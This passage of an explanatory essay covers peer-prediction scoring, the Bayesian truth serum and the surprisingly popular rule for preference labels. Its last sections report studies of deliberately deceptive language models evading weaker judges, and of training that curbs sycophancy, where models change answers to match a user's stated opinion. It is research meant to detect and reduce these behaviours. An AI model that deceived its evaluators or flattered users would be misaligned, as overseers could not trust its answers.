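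The same method could work for taste, because a person who prefers answer A has some reason to think others do too. But the developer would need to know how strongly one rater's taste predicts another's. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating such figures from past ratings, with separate estimates for groups whose tastes differ. If the past raters herded, their labels would make tastes look more alike than they are, and the payments would be wrong.

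### When herding still pays

Honest reporting gets the best score only if the other raters are honest. Suppose everyone in the example says they liked every product. Each report then comes with a 71% forecast that always comes true, so it scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, whereas honest raters would average −0.63. A lone rater who began reporting her dislikes would score only ln 0.54, or −0.62, on each of those reports. Herding is therefore stable and gives everyone a higher score than honesty would. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, also notes that uninformative reports can score at least as well as honest ones.

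Miller and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, charging each rater the score that another rater earns. The payments then add up to zero, so the raters as a group can't profit from herding. But each rater still has the same reason not to be the first to stop herding. Raters who work alone would need some way to settle on the same answer, such as a shared idea of what the employer likes.

Another problem arises when raters have information about their peers that doesn't come from their own taste. Miller and colleagues discuss an economic model of "yes-men", in which a worker has both an opinion about a project and an impression of what the boss will think. Both help the worker predict the boss's report, and no scoring rule can recover the worker's own opinion from a single answer.

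Preference labels have almost the same problem. Suppose a rater prefers a short answer but has learned from months of feedback that 80% of colleagues choose long ones. If the payment rule uses the forecasts from the example, with "long" in place of "liked", an honest label earns −0.65 on average and a false one earns −0.52. The false label pays more because it leads to a forecast closer to the 80% the rater has learned to expect.

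Miller and colleagues recommend asking separately about anything that would help predict the next report. For example, each member of a panel of economists and computer scientists could judge a proposal from the viewpoint of both fields. A developer could similarly ask raters which answer they prefer and, separately, which they think others will choose.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, asks for both. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. The organiser doesn't need to know in advance how opinions are distributed. One part of the payment, the prediction score, rewards accurate predictions. The other part, the information score, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than raters predicted:

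information score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose raters predict that 25% will choose A and 75% will choose B, but 40% choose A. Everyone who chose A scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and everyone who chose B scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. A bonus for agreement would have favoured B, the majority's choice. (The average is a geometric mean, which makes no difference here if all raters made the same prediction.)

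Honesty pays because people's own tastes affect their predictions. Suppose everyone knows that either 40% or 10% of people prefer A, and that the two are equally likely. Somebody who prefers A has seen one piece of evidence for the higher figure and should now be 80% sure of it, which makes their prediction 34%. Somebody who prefers B should be only 40% sure of it and predict 22%. The average prediction lies between these two, so people who prefer A expect their answer to beat it. If everyone else is honest, the expected information scores are:

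| | Answers A | Answers B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Prefers B | −0.33 | 0.02 |

People who prefer A expect other raters to outnumber them by about two to one, and still do best by saying what they prefer.

There is some evidence that this works with real people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the rule mainly with questionnaires that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The rule heavily penalised people who claimed to know these items, and people paid according to their scores made fewer such claims. This method tests whether people are honest about what they recognise, and no similar method can expose somebody who claims to prefer a poem they find dull.

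The mathematical guarantee also requires many respondents. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports that the number needed depends on people's prior beliefs, which the organiser doesn't know. Most InstructGPT comparisons had one rater, and even HelpSteer2 had at most five per sample. A later version of the method, the robust Bayesian truth serum, needs only three people and works for questions with two options. It would suit preference labels better, although a developer that now buys one label per comparison would have to buy three.

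The truth serum is less vulnerable to herding than Miller and colleagues' rule. Mytsyk and colleagues show that if everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the information score is zero, whereas a large honest group gets a positive score on average. But the truth serum doesn't separate an honest group from one in which everybody reports the opposite of what they think, though people are unlikely to do that by accident.

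### What happens when preferences are socially formed?

Raters' predictions are useful even if the developer doesn't base any payment on them. They directly measure perceived peer preference (*p* in the label equation), which an ordinary label may mix with the rater's own taste. If 60% of raters choose the longer answer but expect 80% of others to do so, they overestimate its popularity, though this doesn't show whether the expectation influenced their choices. It would be sensible to ask for the prediction after the rater has saved a label, since the question itself may make raters think about their peers.

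The payments are less reliable when raters have firm beliefs about each other. Suppose all of them privately prefer A, but each is certain that 70% of people prefer B and assumes that everyone else predicts the same. They expect both answers to be exactly as common as predicted, so each answer has an expected information score of zero. The truth serum removes their financial reason to choose B but doesn't create one to choose A, so a slight worry about the employer's opinion could decide their answer.

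If they all choose B, its share is 100% against a predicted 70%, so the rule rewards each rater for herding with a score of ln(1/0.7), or 0.36. They would each have scored 1.20 if they had all chosen A, but nobody had any reason to expect that.

A rater with inside knowledge of how others will choose can also score higher by ignoring their own taste. If a rater knows that 80% will choose the long answer while most raters predict 60%, choosing the long answer scores 0.29 and choosing the short one scores −0.69. The yes-man problem therefore returns whenever some raters know more about their peers than others do.

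*Collective Revelation* illustrates the assumption behind the truth serum by asking whether people prefer red or white wine. It treats each person's taste as an independent random event, like a coin toss, and assumes that everyone knows how such events are distributed. An influence that affects everybody need not violate this assumption, because it is like changing the coin that everyone tosses. Influence within small groups is harder to reconcile with the assumption. If raters in one chat room have picked up the same taste from each other, a rater's own preference is good evidence about colleagues in that room but poor evidence about raters elsewhere.

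None of these rules can undo a change of taste, since a rater who has come to like chatbot prose is being honest in saying so. If other raters underestimate how common the new taste has become, the truth serum will even give the rater a higher score for reporting it.

On a question of taste, peer prediction and the truth serum can elicit at most an honest opinion. They may not elicit even that if there are only a few raters, or if the raters are sure what the others think.

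### Can the minority answer be the right one?

The comparison between actual and predicted votes can be used to pick an answer as well as to pay people. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be in the minority. "Yes" therefore gets fewer votes than predicted and "no" gets more, so the rule picks "no", the correct answer. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help, because both groups are about equally confident.

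Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions with two possible answers, about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but 14% for general knowledge. The general-knowledge study used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and most of their predictions were close to an even split, so the predictions could rarely overturn the majority. Paid raters who put little effort into their predictions might produce the same result.

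The art study shows how a belief that everybody shares can mislead a vote. Each professional takes into account that expensive works are rare, so the vote counts the same information repeatedly. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

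Something similar could happen when raters judge which of two AI answers is more accurate. If most raters assume it is the longer one, but a few have checked that answer and found an error, those few may expect to be outvoted. The rule could then favour their verdict even though they are outvoted. It could do little about an information cascade, because people who see each other copying will also predict the copying.

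On matters of taste, the rule can favour the answer that most people like less. In the example where 40% chose A and raters had predicted 25%, A is surprisingly popular although 60% prefer B, so a developer that followed the rule would train its model to write answers like A. Prelec and colleagues mention artistic merit as a possible application, but their art study asked about market prices, which have a correct answer. It is hard to see why the surprisingly popular poem would be better unless the raters had evidence about some standard beyond their own enjoyment.

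### Scoring models instead of people

These rules need many answers, which language models can provide at far lower cost than people can. *Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019), an early attempt to apply the idea to machines, combined the outputs of automatic classifiers. Classifiers don't predict what other classifiers will answer, so Luo and Liu trained extra models to do it. Two studies from 2026 use language models.

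*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to questions without using their correct answers in training. Several models answer each question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, then estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another model's answer. The model whose answer was read earns the increase in the natural logarithm of that probability, so doubling the probability earns ln 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that an honest and informative answer makes other answers easier to predict.

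To test peer prediction as a training method, Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, treating the answer with the higher peer-prediction score as the preferred one. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. Direct verdicts from a judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In a separate test of how well the methods evaluate answers, direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

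Like peer prediction among people, the method is weak when most participants lean the same way. In one test with four participants, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half the group. Using a much smaller model to make the predictions mostly avoided this. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied widely by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' prior beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics. That would also be a problem for matters of taste, where people's expectations of each other probably differ at least as much.

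Mytsyk and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy with the Bayesian truth serum. They had ChatGPT draft 1,000 true-or-false questions, which they then checked themselves. Each question included a statement in which a user voices an opinion. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 800 of the questions. For each question, the model produced 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". Each response's reward was its truth-serum score within the group of 64, so the training needed neither correct answers nor human preference labels.

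On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user voiced an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Rewarding correct answers reduced sycophancy by about the same amount, as did a simpler method that trained on labelled examples and needed about one-eightieth of the computing power.

The result did not carry over well to the four other models that Mytsyk and colleagues tried. For three, any change on these questions was small enough to be due to chance. The fourth improved, but the researchers had to choose the version by hand because later versions gave the same answer whether or not the user had voiced an opinion. In a different test, with five rounds of pressure from the user, all five models held their position longer on average, and the improvement was statistically significant for three.

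It is also unclear why the method works. When Mytsyk and colleagues rewarded only surprisingly common answers, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything. When they rewarded only accurate predictions, sycophancy fell almost as much as with the full score, even though that reward doesn't depend on the answer. The robust truth serum, which has the stronger guarantee for small groups, did not reduce sycophancy. Sycophancy did fall under a different rule, which rewards agreement more when the answer is rare. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers explains the reduction, but they ran each version only once.

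Both studies score models, and neither paid people to judge AI answers. This matters for the theory because 64 responses from one model come from the same system and prompt, so it is fairly natural to treat them as sharing prior beliefs. Human raters may disagree about what other people like, and they also have to believe that honesty pays. Miller and colleagues warn that someone who answers honestly and loses money through bad luck may blame their honesty for the loss.
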